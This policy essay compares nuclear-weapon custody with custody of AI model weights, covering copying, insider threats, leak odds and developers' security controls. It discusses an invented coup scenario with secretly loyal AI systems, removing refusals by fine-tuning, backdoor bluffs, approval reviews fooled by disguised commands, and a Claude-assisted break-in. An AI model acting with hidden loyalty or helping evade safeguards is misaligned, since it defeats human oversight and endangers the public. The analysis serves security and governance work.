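# Copyable model weights and the limits of custody as a check on those who hold powerful AI

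## How divided custody restrains those who hold weapons

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, some fairly simple software and enough suitable chips can run the model, so who should hold the weights is partly a question about power. Armed forces have long faced a similar question about weapons. A common answer is to put the weapons, their supply and the right to order their use into different hands, so that nobody can act alone. Custody, one part of that answer, means physical or technical possession of a thing, as distinct from the right to order its use. A bomb is in one place at a time, but anyone with access to a file can make a complete copy and leave the original in place, and this difference affects how well custody carries over to AI.

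### Custody, provision and command

Provision is the supply of whatever a force needs to operate, such as money, fuel or ammunition. In the United States, Congress holds much of this power, and the Constitution bars it from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Command is the authority to order the use of weapons. According to *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons.

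*History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978) describes how the United States divided custody of nuclear air defense missiles in the 1960s. The National Guard manned more than half of the active air defense units in the continental United States, including some with nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. Because the Guardsmen were not Defense Department employees, they could not have custody of the warheads. The crew at each site had the missile and took orders from the continental air defense command, but a separate US detachment controlled access to the arming plug, a part the warhead needed to work.

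Custody matters most when command fails. A crew that has decided to disobey an order to hold fire is still physically able to shoot, and a crew whose legislature has cut off its money can still use the ammunition already in the depot. If someone else holds a plug that the weapon needs to fire, neither crew can use it, at least for a while.

### Civilian custody of the bomb, 1946 to 1967

The early American nuclear arsenal is the clearest case of a state keeping weapons away from the people meant to fire them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the development, manufacture and custody of atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), run by five full-time civilians. Congress had rejected a bill that would have let serving officers help run the agency. The president could direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces, but until he did, they had none except on short loans for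 training. When the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed President Truman in April 1947, the stockpile came to about 13 weapons, none of them assembled.

The armed forces still wanted custody. In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who headed the military's atomic weapons organization, drafted the case for a transfer. He argued that a function "controlled by two masters" leaves room for a failure to act, and that men who will use a weapon in battle need to have handled and repaired it beforehand. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, answered that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Truman sided with the civilians that July. The civilians' objection was probably not only technical. In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) finds in Lilienthal's journals a fear that the military was far too eager to use the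 bomb.

Truman and Eisenhower then reduced civilian custody in small steps. In 1950 Truman let the forces keep non-nuclear bomb assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The AEC kept the capsules of fissile material in the United States, ready to be sent by fast aircraft. This division was still a strong one, since a bomber unit overseas had everything except the part that made the bomb nuclear. In 1951 Truman sent a few capsules to Guam, a decision he made before he spoke to the AEC. In 1953 Eisenhower approved sending enough capsules to match the assemblies at bases and on ships where the United States needed no other government's consent. From 1955 he held back only the weapons with yields above 600 kilotons. In 1959 he gave the forces custody of those too, wherever they were already deployed with military units, and the forces then had more than four-fifths of the stockpile.

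By 1966 the AEC was due to keep 1,800 weapons, about 6 percent of the total, and it stored them at Defense Department sites. Its own chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing them over to the department, which would cut 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967, and civilian custody ended with little fuss.

The AEC's custody had been weak long before that. According to the official history, Site Baker, one of the permanent storage sites, had eleven AEC staff and about 500 military personnel, some 200 of them guards. The AEC could not have maintained the weapons there without the military personnel. After 1955 the AEC had to post civilians on bomber bases and ships to keep custody of the high-yield weapons. The services found this awkward, so the AEC began to appoint the commanding officers of those bases and ships as its custodians. This gave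 custody to the officers whose forces would deliver the weapons, which AEC custody was supposed to prevent.

AEC custody was also weak in emergencies, because the custodians depended largely on military communications. Under a 1956 procedure, certain senior commanders could declare a defense emergency. Once word reached the custodians through normal military channels, they would release every finished weapon without specific approval from the president. A 1960 revision moved the decision up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services. As early as 1951, at least one AEC commissioner thought the agency's custody was "an empty concept".

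That judgment seems too harsh for the early years. A practice alert in June 1955 revealed potentially serious delays in transferring weapons, and the Joint Chiefs complained the next year that AEC custody was limiting the readiness of units in the field. Those complaints are decent evidence that divided custody constrained the military. A planner worried about surprise attack would see the delays as a defect, but slowing down a rash order is most of the reason to divide custody. Students of nuclear command use the term always/never dilemma for the problem that a weapon should always work when the proper authority orders it and never otherwise, while measures that serve one aim tend to hurt the other. Wellerstein suspects that a more cavalier attitude in the late 1940s and early 1950s could have ended in disaster, which is plausible but impossible to test.

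Wellerstein also finds no single decision that ended civilian custody. The Cold War made speed more valuable, and later commissioners fought less hard than Lilienthal had. Engineers meanwhile moved from removable capsules to sealed cores, which made it impractical to store the nuclear part separately. Wellerstein qualifies this last cause, because designers could have built weapons around separate custody if anyone had made it a priority. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), likewise treats custody as part of a wider problem of civilian control over operations, which includes where a weapon sits and how ready it is to fire. Legal title gives a civilian little control over a warhead that is already mounted on a missile.

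### Two people and a code

As civilian custody faded, procedures and hardware replaced some of the protection it had provided. The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people to be present with a nuclear weapon, each able to recognize a wrong or forbidden step by the other. This guards well against a lone saboteur or someone having a breakdown, but much less against two people acting together or a whole crew following a rogue commander's orders.

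The permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps the holder of a weapon from using it. It came out of a dispute over American nuclear weapons in Europe. By 1960 some NATO allies' units had these weapons mounted on aircraft and missiles on alert, with American custodians beside them. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the sites late that year and came home angry. The law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, and the members doubted that one custodian next to a loaded allied aircraft satisfied it. They recommended links on all the weapons in NATO Europe. President Kennedy also had doubts. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, he stopped sending weapons to the NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way.

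Kennedy gave the order in June 1962, in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). It covered the weapons of American as well as allied forces. An attached memorandum by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, is unusually frank about what such a lock can do. Wiesner listed four possible aims, in order of technical difficulty:

1. to stop a psychotic individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
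3. to prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
4. to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

He thought the available equipment would further protect against disturbed individuals and would certainly deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. It could not fully prevent people from using the weapons after seizing them. Full prevention would require engineers to develop a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

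Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If circumstances required, the custodial officer in the field could have it, and the weapon would then be exactly as ready and as well controlled as it had been without a lock. So a lock restrains the people holding the weapon only as long as somebody else keeps the code. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had pushed for the locks but worried about fitting them to every system before anyone had experience operating them. The budget request was $23.3 million.

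Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, writes that the locks guard against enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies, and that concern about allies was the original motive. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* reports that Pender, a State Department official, noted that the device could not prevent a seizure but would probably remove the main motive for one. This is a good argument about bombs, because a thief without the code has gone to great trouble for a weapon he may never get to work, and the owner already knows it is gone.

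### What the arrangement relies on

Economists call a good rivalrous when one party's possession or use of it denies it to others. A warhead is rivalrous, and so is an arming plug. Divided custody, as the Americans practiced it, relied on four properties:

1. Possession by one party excludes possession by another.
2. Somebody notices a loss.
3. The owner can recover a lost item.
4. Use requires something that another party holds.

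A capsule could be in only one place, so one stored in an AEC vault in the United States could not also be on Guam. Custodians could detect a loss mostly by counting. A 1953 directive made one military office responsible for knowing the location and status of every atomic weapon in the Defense Department's custody at all times, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's books with the material on its shelves. The Joint Chiefs also planned for recovery, ruling in 1955 that where the United States lacked unrestricted control, commanders should store no more weapons than they could quickly remove in an emergency. Bomber and missile crews also depended on other people for the capsule, the plug or the code they needed.

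None of these properties is absolute, even for physical weapons. Guards can collude, the people who take inventory can falsify it, and a skilled group with enough time might defeat a lock. But the damage is limited, because stealing one bomb gives the thief only that bomb and leaves the owner with one fewer.

### What model weights are, and why there are many copies

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Running it to produce outputs, which engineers call inference, means converting a user's text into numbers and combining them with the weights through repeated multiplication and addition. The software that directs this arithmetic is short by the standards of commercial programs. Nearly all the difference in capability between models of the same design comes from their weights. In training, the developer starts with random weights and runs a program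 that adjusts them slightly, over an enormous number of steps, until the model's predictions are good.

The size of the file is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Rounding every weight to half a byte cuts that to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Spending more on training the same weights does not make the file larger, so one person can carry the result of months of work by a very large data center.

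Unlike its weights, the chips that run the model are as rivalrous as warheads. They are mostly accelerators, processors built for this kind of arithmetic. While one party is using a chip, no one else can, and a second chip has to come from a factory. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) compare chips to the uranium and plutonium of a weapons program, as a finite physical input without which there is no product. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the two-terabyte model would need at least 25 of them just to hold its weights.

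A warhead can do its job while stored in a bunker for years, but weights are useful only when loaded onto a machine, and ordinary operation produces copies of them from the start. A large training run lasts for weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which will fail, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which the run can resume. Each checkpoint contains a complete set of the weights at that moment. It is often several times larger than the finished model because it also includes running figures needed to continue training. Developers keep many of these snapshots to compare them or to train variants from them. They also keep backups at other sites, since losing the only copy to a fire or a bad disk would waste the whole run.

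Serving customers requires still more copies. Each group of accelerators that answers requests needs a full set of weights in its own memory, and a popular model needs many groups. If a developer ran 10,000 accelerators in groups of 50, it would have 200 complete sets loaded at once, in addition to the stored files. Some of these sets will be in other companies' buildings. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services as well as directly.

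All of this copying is routine, and the developer has authorized it. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download, and Klyman and Piliero point out that very little can then stop a model from spreading. They quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, who wants the United States and its competitors to find a "permissive action link for AI". A permissive action link is a lock built into the one warhead it protects, whereas a lock for weights would have to work on every copy at once, including those already loaded in an accelerator's memory, where the chip must be able to read them to run the model.

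## What a second copy does to divided custody

American custody of nuclear weapons relied on four properties that weights lack. The argument is that custody of weights therefore cannot serve the same purpose.

1. A custodian restrains a force by holding something the force lacks. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the custodian and the people under restraint can each have a complete set.
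2. Custodians of warheads detect a theft by counting. Copying removes nothing, so the count still comes out right afterwards. The custodian has to catch someone in the act of copying, or learn of the copy later from what its holder does with it.
3. An owner who recovers a stolen warhead has undone the theft. An owner who finds a stolen file and deletes it cannot tell whether the thief made another one first.
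4. A warhead does not work without its plug or its code. Plaintext weights, meaning weights in unencrypted form, are complete. Their holder needs nothing more from the developer, only ordinary software and enough chips.
5. Therefore, once a party with enough chips has its own plaintext copy, nobody can restrain that party by withholding the weights.

This conclusion applies only once somebody has made an unauthorized copy. Until then, a custodian of weights can restrain people much as the AEC did. But the AEC could have lost one capsule and still controlled the others, whereas a custodian of weights who fails once has nothing left to withhold from whoever got the copy.

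The claim about counting is the most debatable because the files are so large. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of controls built into chips, acknowledges that the terabyte size of leading models may make unauthorized copying somewhat easier to detect. This is probably true at the edge of a developer's network, where two terabytes going out to an unfamiliar address would look odd. File size helps much less inside a data center, where training software routinely writes checkpoints at least that large.

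*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotope ratios and detect traces of fissile material, but there is nothing equivalent to measure for AI capabilities. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one. Similarly, a search can reveal a hidden copy of a model, but it cannot prove that there are none, because the inspector may have looked in the wrong place.

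One real case bears on whether leaked weights can be recovered. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of LLaMA, its language model. Within a week people had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*. The think tank considers this kind of spread irreversible, since people can store the file offline on any number of devices and nobody can trace every copy.

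A copy also frees its holder from the developer's rules. Developers train their models to refuse some requests. Customers who use a model over the internet have to accept those refusals, but someone with the weights can remove them by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Klyman and Piliero note that this is easy and inexpensive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a company could partly remedy this by announcing, truthfully or as a bluff, that it has hidden backdoors in its weights. A thief would then have to worry that running the weights could expose him to attack. Like the locks on bombs in Europe, the announcement might deter a foreign intelligence service, but an employee who knows whether the backdoors exist has much less to fear.

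### Copies outside the building and copies inside it

Most people who worry about model weights are thinking of exfiltration, which means moving the weights out of the systems where they are meant to stay. The thief may be a foreign agent, a criminal or a departing employee, and has to get the weights past the developer's controls and then find chips to run them on.

A copy can also stay inside the developer's own systems. Someone who already controls part of the developer's computing capacity can load another set of weights onto it and leave them out of the inventory. Controls on outgoing data would not detect this copy, because no file leaves those systems. The chips and electricity it needs are already there, and a technician walking past could not tell that a few dozen accelerators were running an unrecorded model.

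Whether a copy inside or outside the developer matters more depends on who is under suspicion. A foreign spy needs a copy outside. The developer's own leaders and staff have little reason to steal a model they can already run, so if the aim is to restrain them, the copy inside is the bigger problem.

Suppose a law requires a developer to deposit its model's weights with a government agency and to run the model only with the agency's consent. The developer keeps its own copies because it has customers to serve. If the agency refuses consent, the developer still has a working model and the machines to run it on, however well the agency guards its copy. A bomber crew on Guam in 1950, by contrast, had no nuclear capsule of its own. The agency has the law on its side and could send inspectors or cut off the power, but its custody of the weights does not help it enforce the refusal.

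Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine what insiders might do with this freedom in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy. People who seize power have always needed help from others, though sometimes not much. By their account, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, and such coups worked because other forces did not step in. A leader with enough capable AI systems might need hardly anyone. They expect any plotters to be leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials.

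None of those people would have to steal anything. Davidson and colleagues point out that a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored access on grounds such as productivity or legal liability, and that a head of state could make the same demand citing national security. Senior people also influence how a company allocates its chips and could direct more of them to their own projects. As AI takes over research work, fewer employees would be around to notice. When the report came out in the spring of 2025, no rule required companies to tell the public what their internal models could do.

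In one invented scenario, the head of a government AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has those systems make every later model secretly loyal to him. The military then deploys drones and tanks with the same hidden loyalty, and he uses combat robots to surround the White House. No one moves the weights without authorization, because the government itself accepts the compromised systems.

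Such a person may need to divert only a little computing power. Davidson and colleagues start from a projection that by 2030 the largest AI company will have chips capable of about 10^23 operations a second. They divide this by estimates of how many operations a human brain performs each second, which range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI is as efficient as a brain by then, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers. Even at the bottom of that range, one percent of its capacity would run 10,000 of them around the clock. Someone reviewing chip use might easily mistake that one percent for ordinary experiments.

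Much of this is speculative, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. But even without a coup, custody is in trouble if a person with authority over chips can run a model off the books, which is easy to believe of any organization whose bosses can overrule the security team. There is also some evidence from nuclear security. In *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, an article from Stanford's research center CISAC, the political scientist Scott Sagan says that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Unsolved thefts may be different, and the nuclear thieves had to get the material out of the building.

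Davidson and colleagues want security that holds against even the most senior insiders, which is hard for staff to provide when their own managers are under suspicion. Among other measures, they suggest requiring several people's permission before anyone can use a model without guardrails, and taking a digital fingerprint of each model as soon as training ends. The fingerprint is a short number that a program calculates from the entire file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change it. Anyone who has kept the number can later check whether somebody has tampered with the model, for instance by training a secret loyalty into it. The check does not detect copying, because copying leaves the original unchanged and an exact copy has the same fingerprint.

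### How the number of holders changes the risk

An obvious way to prevent one party from controlling a model alone is to give other parties a copy. Suppose the developer, a government agency and an independent trustee each hold the full weights and have chips to run them. If one holder shuts the others out, the other two can still run the model. However, any of the three can now leak it.

Suppose each holder of a full copy has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in any given year, a figure invented for illustration. The probability that one holder goes five years without a leak is 0.98^5, or about 0.90, so the chance of a leak in that time is about 10 percent. Three holders over five years make fifteen holder-years, so the probability that none of them leaks is 0.98^15, or about 0.74, and the chance that at least one copy escapes is about 26 percent. In general, with n holders, t years and a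 yearly leak rate of p, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). Over ten years, that chance is about 18 percent for one holder and 45 percent for three.

Physical custody can work the other way around. If each custodian of a weapon holds a different part and a thief needs every part, each added custodian makes theft harder. The table compares the two arrangements over five years, with the same 2 percent rate.

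| Number of holders | Each holds a full copy: chance that at least one leaks | Each holds a necessary part: chance that all of them leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 26.1% | 0.09% |

A threshold split divides a secret so that only a set number of holders together can rebuild it. Splitting weights this way is an attempt to give them the benefits of the right-hand column.

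Full copies do reduce the risk that access to the model is denied. Suppose each holder also has a 10 percent chance, over the same five years, of refusing to let anyone else use it. The chance of denial is then 10 percent with one holder but 0.1 percent with three, because all three would have to refuse. Going from one holder to three therefore nearly eliminates the risk of denial but raises the risk of escape from about 10 percent to 26 percent. Someone who mainly fears terrorists should prefer one holder, while someone who mainly fears the developer may well prefer three.

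Davidson and colleagues describe the same trade-off between the risk of a coup and the risk of proliferation, and would settle it separately for each kind of capability. They would not share military capabilities widely, but would have several government bodies oversee them. They would give hacking capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and would make help with strategy available to most people.

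They recommend sharing access, though, which does not have to mean sharing a copy. An auditor can use a model on the developer's machines without holding the file, which adds much less to the risk of a leak than a copy would. But the developer can cut the auditor off at any time, so this access does not protect against denial.

The leak figures assume that the holders leak independently of one another. If they rent from the same cloud company or run the same flawed software, their leaks would tend to happen together. This lowers the chance of at least one leak, as long as each holder's own five-year risk stays at 9.6 percent. If the three always leaked together or not at all, the chance would be 9.6 percent, the same as for one holder. If their leaks never coincided, it would be 28.8 percent, so 26 percent is close to the worst case. But dependence weakens the protection against denial. Three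 agencies that answer to the same president could all refuse at once, which would push the 0.1 percent figure back toward 10 percent.

A bigger assumption is that the 2 percent stays the same as the number of holders grows. Sagan (2004) argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear facilities may make them less secure. In a commentary on that paper, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agrees that guards are unlike spare parts in a machine because they affect each other's performance. He extends the point to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a security task.

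Sharing custody of weights could make each holder more or less careful. Unless somebody has marked the copies, a leaked file does not show which holder lost it, so each of the three might take less care. If that raised each holder's yearly leak rate to 3 percent, the chance of a leak in five years would be 37 percent. If the holders watched one another closely and the rate fell to 1 percent, the chance would be 14 percent, still higher than for a single holder with a yearly rate of 2 percent. To match that single holder, each of the three would need a yearly rate of about 0.67 percent.

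The risk of a leak also depends heavily on the weakest holder. If two careful holders each have a 1 percent chance of a leak per year and a careless one has a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak in five years is about 30 percent, and the careless holder accounts for most of it. Meta's experience with LLaMA was an extreme case of this, though it is a poor guide to how three well-guarded institutions would do.

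### Klaus Fuchs and the copied bomb

A good objection is that copying is nothing new. Spies copied the design of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, yet guarding uranium and plutonium remained worthwhile for decades afterwards.

The most damaging of the spies was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British atomic mission. The British vouched for him and the Americans made no further inquiry, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the uranium-235 used in bombs. He then spent almost two years at Los Alamos, where he helped make the first bombs. He once handed over 13 papers and a report of 35 to 40 pages on separating uranium isotopes, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*, which also mentions a scale drawing of the plutonium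 bomb among the documents he took.

The United States was slow to find out, much as we would expect from the argument about copying. Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and he was arrested only in early 1950.

Yet the Soviet Union gained less from this than one might expect. The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs and three other scientists and technicians had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months, and it accepted that the Soviets might have succeeded without them. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had urged Stalin to start the program, later put the saving at one or two years at most. The two estimates are fairly believable because they are close even though the committee, which was assessing a betrayal, had some reason to think the damage large and Flerov had every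 reason to minimize it.

In its study, the committee also explains why the gain was limited. The Soviets had to design a practical weapon and produce enough fissile material for it. Fuchs helped with both, but in producing the material he could only save them some mistakes. The Americans had built three plants for uranium-235, each using a different process, before they learned that gaseous diffusion was far superior. With Fuchs's papers, the Soviets could skip the inferior processes, but they still had to build a plant. Flerov likewise said that the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium had to come from Soviet work.

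The objection holds for bombs but only partly for weights, because weights are more than a design. The closest match to the design Fuchs copied would be a developer's training code and research notes, and whoever stole those would still have to pay for the training run. Stealing the weights is closer to stealing the plutonium along with the design, because the thief can skip the training run and needs only enough chips to run the model.

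The comparison with Fuchs shows that a stolen model becomes outdated, which the step-by-step argument ignores. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold every year, so less wealthy groups can often match a leading model one or two years later. By that estimate, stealing a model saves the thief roughly as much time as the atomic spies saved the Soviet Union. A country might tolerate losing that much of its lead if AI progressed steadily, but the loss would be much harder to tolerate if AI began to speed up its own development. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research.

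The aging of models also gives no protection against a copy inside the developer. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, so an insider's hidden copy can be more capable than any model available to the people who are supposed to check on him.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

The other strong objection is that weights do nothing without chips. This matters for a copy outside the building, because if chips are hard to get, control over their provision can still restrain someone after custody has failed. It does not restrain an insider who runs the model on the developer's own chips.

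Hendrycks and colleagues build much of their strategy on advanced AI chips, which they want governments to treat like enriched uranium, with licenses, inventories and inspections. But they compare leaked weights to a published recipe for a biological weapon, which anyone can go on using indefinitely. They also doubt that any company could stop a rival superpower from stealing its weights without unacceptable drawbacks. Trying could take years and would drive out foreign talent, and Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They would settle for security that stops well-resourced terrorists and insiders who leak out of conviction. That target is sensible for nonproliferation, but it does not cover the executives who worry Davidson and colleagues.

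Other writers reject the comparison altogether. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, so controlling those materials physically prevents a country from building a bomb. AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses, and they think it is difficult or impossible to contain. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that chips can't play the role that uranium does in arms control, because smugglers have already moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware.

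Klyman and Piliero liken chips to fissile material, but their position is somewhere in between because they see no AI equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear work. A country can run a power reactor without making bomb-grade fuel, whereas the same AI model could help one chemist find a drug and another make a nerve agent.

The disagreement is largely about how well governments can control chips, and most of it concerns the spread of AI between countries. Divided custody within one country requires less, because the custodian has to keep track of only one developer's machines. A legislature can also order that developer to let inspectors in, whereas a treaty body cannot force a state that refuses. A domestic custodian might therefore still be worth having even if the critics are right that an international agency for AI would fail.

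The two camps hardly differ on copying itself. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that even some advocates of controlling chips concede that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. She still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right for custody, since the American nuclear record shows fairly exactly what a custodian of weights would lack.

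AI Frontiers points out a difference between nuclear weapons and AI models that makes the custodian's job somewhat easier. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's standing, whereas an AI model's value depends on how well it performs. A warhead that went missing ten years ago is still an emergency, but a custodian who has lost track of a ten-year-old model can probably let it go and should worry more about the one that finished training last week.

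## Access rules and limits on outgoing data

Since a single unauthorized copy can defeat custody for good, developers put most of their effort into preventing the first one. They restrict where the weights can be stored and who can access them, and they limit how fast data can leave. Most of these controls are ordinary corporate security. The exception is the limit on outgoing data, which is useful mostly because the weight file is so large.

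### Ten controls at one developer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February, lists ten controls on the weights of its more capable models.

Several of the access rules concern where the weights are. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research institute, advises developers to gather all copies onto a small number of closely watched systems and to let fewer people access the weights. Anthropic has set up its cloud accounts so that nobody can write weights to a storage location outside its security perimeter. The perimeter has to be large because it includes machines at several cloud companies. Anthropic also divides its network into segments, so that an intruder who takes over a less sensitive machine cannot easily move to one that holds weights.

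Under two-person approval, an employee who wants access to the weights needs a second employee to approve the request, as in the two-person rule used by nuclear forces. A thief who has bribed one engineer or stolen one password still needs a second engineer or password. Holders of privileged cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour, which leaves a thief with a stolen login little time to use it.

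Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights. Employees' devices run only software from an approved list, so emailed malware should fail to start. Staff log in with a hardware key, a small physical token that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page captures nothing useful. Even an attacker with valid credentials can't perform sensitive operations from outside approved network locations.

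The last two are a central monitoring service that pools activity records and raises an alarm when it detects unusual patterns, and a cap on how fast data can leave sensitive systems.

It is hard to know from outside how well a second approver performs, but the same document gives some reason for doubt. Anthropic's programmers use its model Claude to write code, and they usually have to approve any command that is not on their approved list before Claude can run it. Anthropic found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thinks this is probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious and stop looking carefully. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and more serious, so their approvers may stay more alert, but very few of the requests they see would come from thieves.

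The company's next report, in August 2026, lists the same ten controls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, blacked out the caveats, and did not identify the six. The redaction is defensible, since publishing a list of weak points would help thieves. But outsiders therefore cannot tell whether two-person approval, for example, is one of the stronger or weaker controls.

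### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also supplied the scale that most people now use to compare developers. Each level describes the most capable attacker that a developer's security can probably stop. The wording below follows the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025).

| Level | Attackers that the security can probably stop |
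|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Most professionals making opportunistic attempts, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as the intelligence services of major powers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

Level 3 is meant to protect against insiders as well as criminals, and insiders matter most if the aim is to restrain the developer itself. Journalists usually leave them out, explaining level 3 as security against criminals and levels 4 and 5 as security against states.

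### Whom Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic designs its protections for the more capable models to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It does not design them to stop sophisticated insiders, state programs that target the company specifically, or the roughly ten non-state groups with resources comparable to those programs.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as anyone inside the company who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. The definition doesn't depend on skill, so a junior engineer who can file a request qualifies, even if the second person who reviews it would turn it down.

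This exclusion used to be narrower. Before May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, excluded state programs that work through a compromised insider. Version 2.2 of the policy, introduced that month, extended the exclusion to every employee who meets the definition above, whether or not a state is involved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the stricter protections, the same month.

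How many people this covers depends on what counts as a system that processes weights. Training clusters and the accelerators that run models for customers both process weights, so the group could include a large share of the technical staff. The 2025 policy discusses insiders as employees, so it is unclear how Anthropic classifies people at the cloud companies that own many of the machines.

The ten controls apply to engineers with access as they do to everyone else, even though these engineers are out of scope, and the controls surely stop some careless or impulsive behavior. But Anthropic does not claim that they would stop a determined person in this group, and it says that doing so would take more investment in security than it has made so far. The people who can request access to weights are exactly the people whom two-person approval regulates, so Anthropic does not claim that its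 two-person rule would stop a determined person who is subject to it.

### The security reviews of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that neither fully reaches level 3.

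Anthropic disputed this account of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the rating's precision, but not obviously a reason to raise it, because outside reviewers cannot see either a company's undisclosed controls or its weaknesses. Anthropic also concedes much of the substance in its August report, where it leaves sophisticated insiders and well-equipped states out of scope and says that no leading developer, itself included, can yet stop them.

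Anthropic's own documents make "just below level 3" quite plausible. Even without access to the company, a reviewer could notice that RAND's level 3 includes insiders, while Anthropic claims protection only against unsophisticated ones.

A closer inspection could settle the matter, and Anthropic has already given outsiders access for other purposes. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company gave METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews. Security reviewers could work under a similar arrangement, though this would give a few more people inside access.

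Both companies have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies to fight state espionage (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Moving up a level would take much more than hiring. Rosen's list of measures, as Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, includes cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. All of these measures could slow model development, which is presumably why companies in a race have not done more on their own. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require them.

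Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent because it keeps adding computing capacity at providers whose security is uneven and because attackers' tools improve along with AI, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In September 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. That kind of break-in falls far short of getting the weights, but a national intelligence service has far more resources than three people at a small firm.
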